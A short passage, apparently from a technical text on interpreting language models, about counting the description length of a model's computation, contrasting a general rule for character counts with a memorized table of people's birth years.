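The experiment would also have to count the bits in the formulas, the directions they use and the computation that places each input on its curve. For a character count, that computation is a short rule that works for any text, but for a person's year of birth it includes a table with an entry for every person whose birth year the model has memorized.
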